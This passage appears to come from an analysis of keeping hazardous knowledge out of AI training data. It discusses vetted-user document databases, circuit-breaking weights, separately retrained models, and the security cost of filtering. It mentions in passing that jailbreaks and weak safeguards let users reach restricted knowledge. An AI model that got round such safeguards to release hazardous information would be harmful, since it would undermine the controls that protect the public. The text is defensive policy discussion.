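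Refusal training separates these users less reliably, because the model contains the same knowledge whoever is asking. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. If the documents are kept in a separate database, a jailbreak cannot make the model reveal one that the system never gave it. The company can also record every search, correct the documents without retraining the model, and withdraw a user's access the same day. Companies can protect customer records similarly, by keeping them out of the training data and checking who may look them up.

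This arrangement protects only information that people cannot easily find elsewhere. The papers in the forget set came from a public database, so a model with ordinary web search could retrieve many of them for anyone. The company would have to restrict the model's web searches as well, and users could still paste in papers they found themselves. A vetted user could also copy restricted documents and pass them on.

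The arrangement also conflicts with circuit breaking, which would stop vetted users from getting useful answers. O'Brien and colleagues implemented circuit breaking as a small set of added weights, so a company could probably leave those weights out for vetted users and include them for everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this, and it would work only while the company controls the model.

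It is also unclear how well a filtered model would perform at expert work. The filtered model almost matched the unfiltered one when a single abstract contained the answer, but a researcher's question may depend on background that takes years to learn. As an alternative, Rathi and Radford propose retraining a separate version on the removed material, which would probably give trusted users a better model. However, the company would then have to protect weights that contain the hazardous knowledge, and updating that knowledge would require more training.

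Filtering may also make the public version less safe. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to notice and avoid them. A programmer using the filtered model could then end up with less secure software, and might not be one of the vetted users who can get the missing information.
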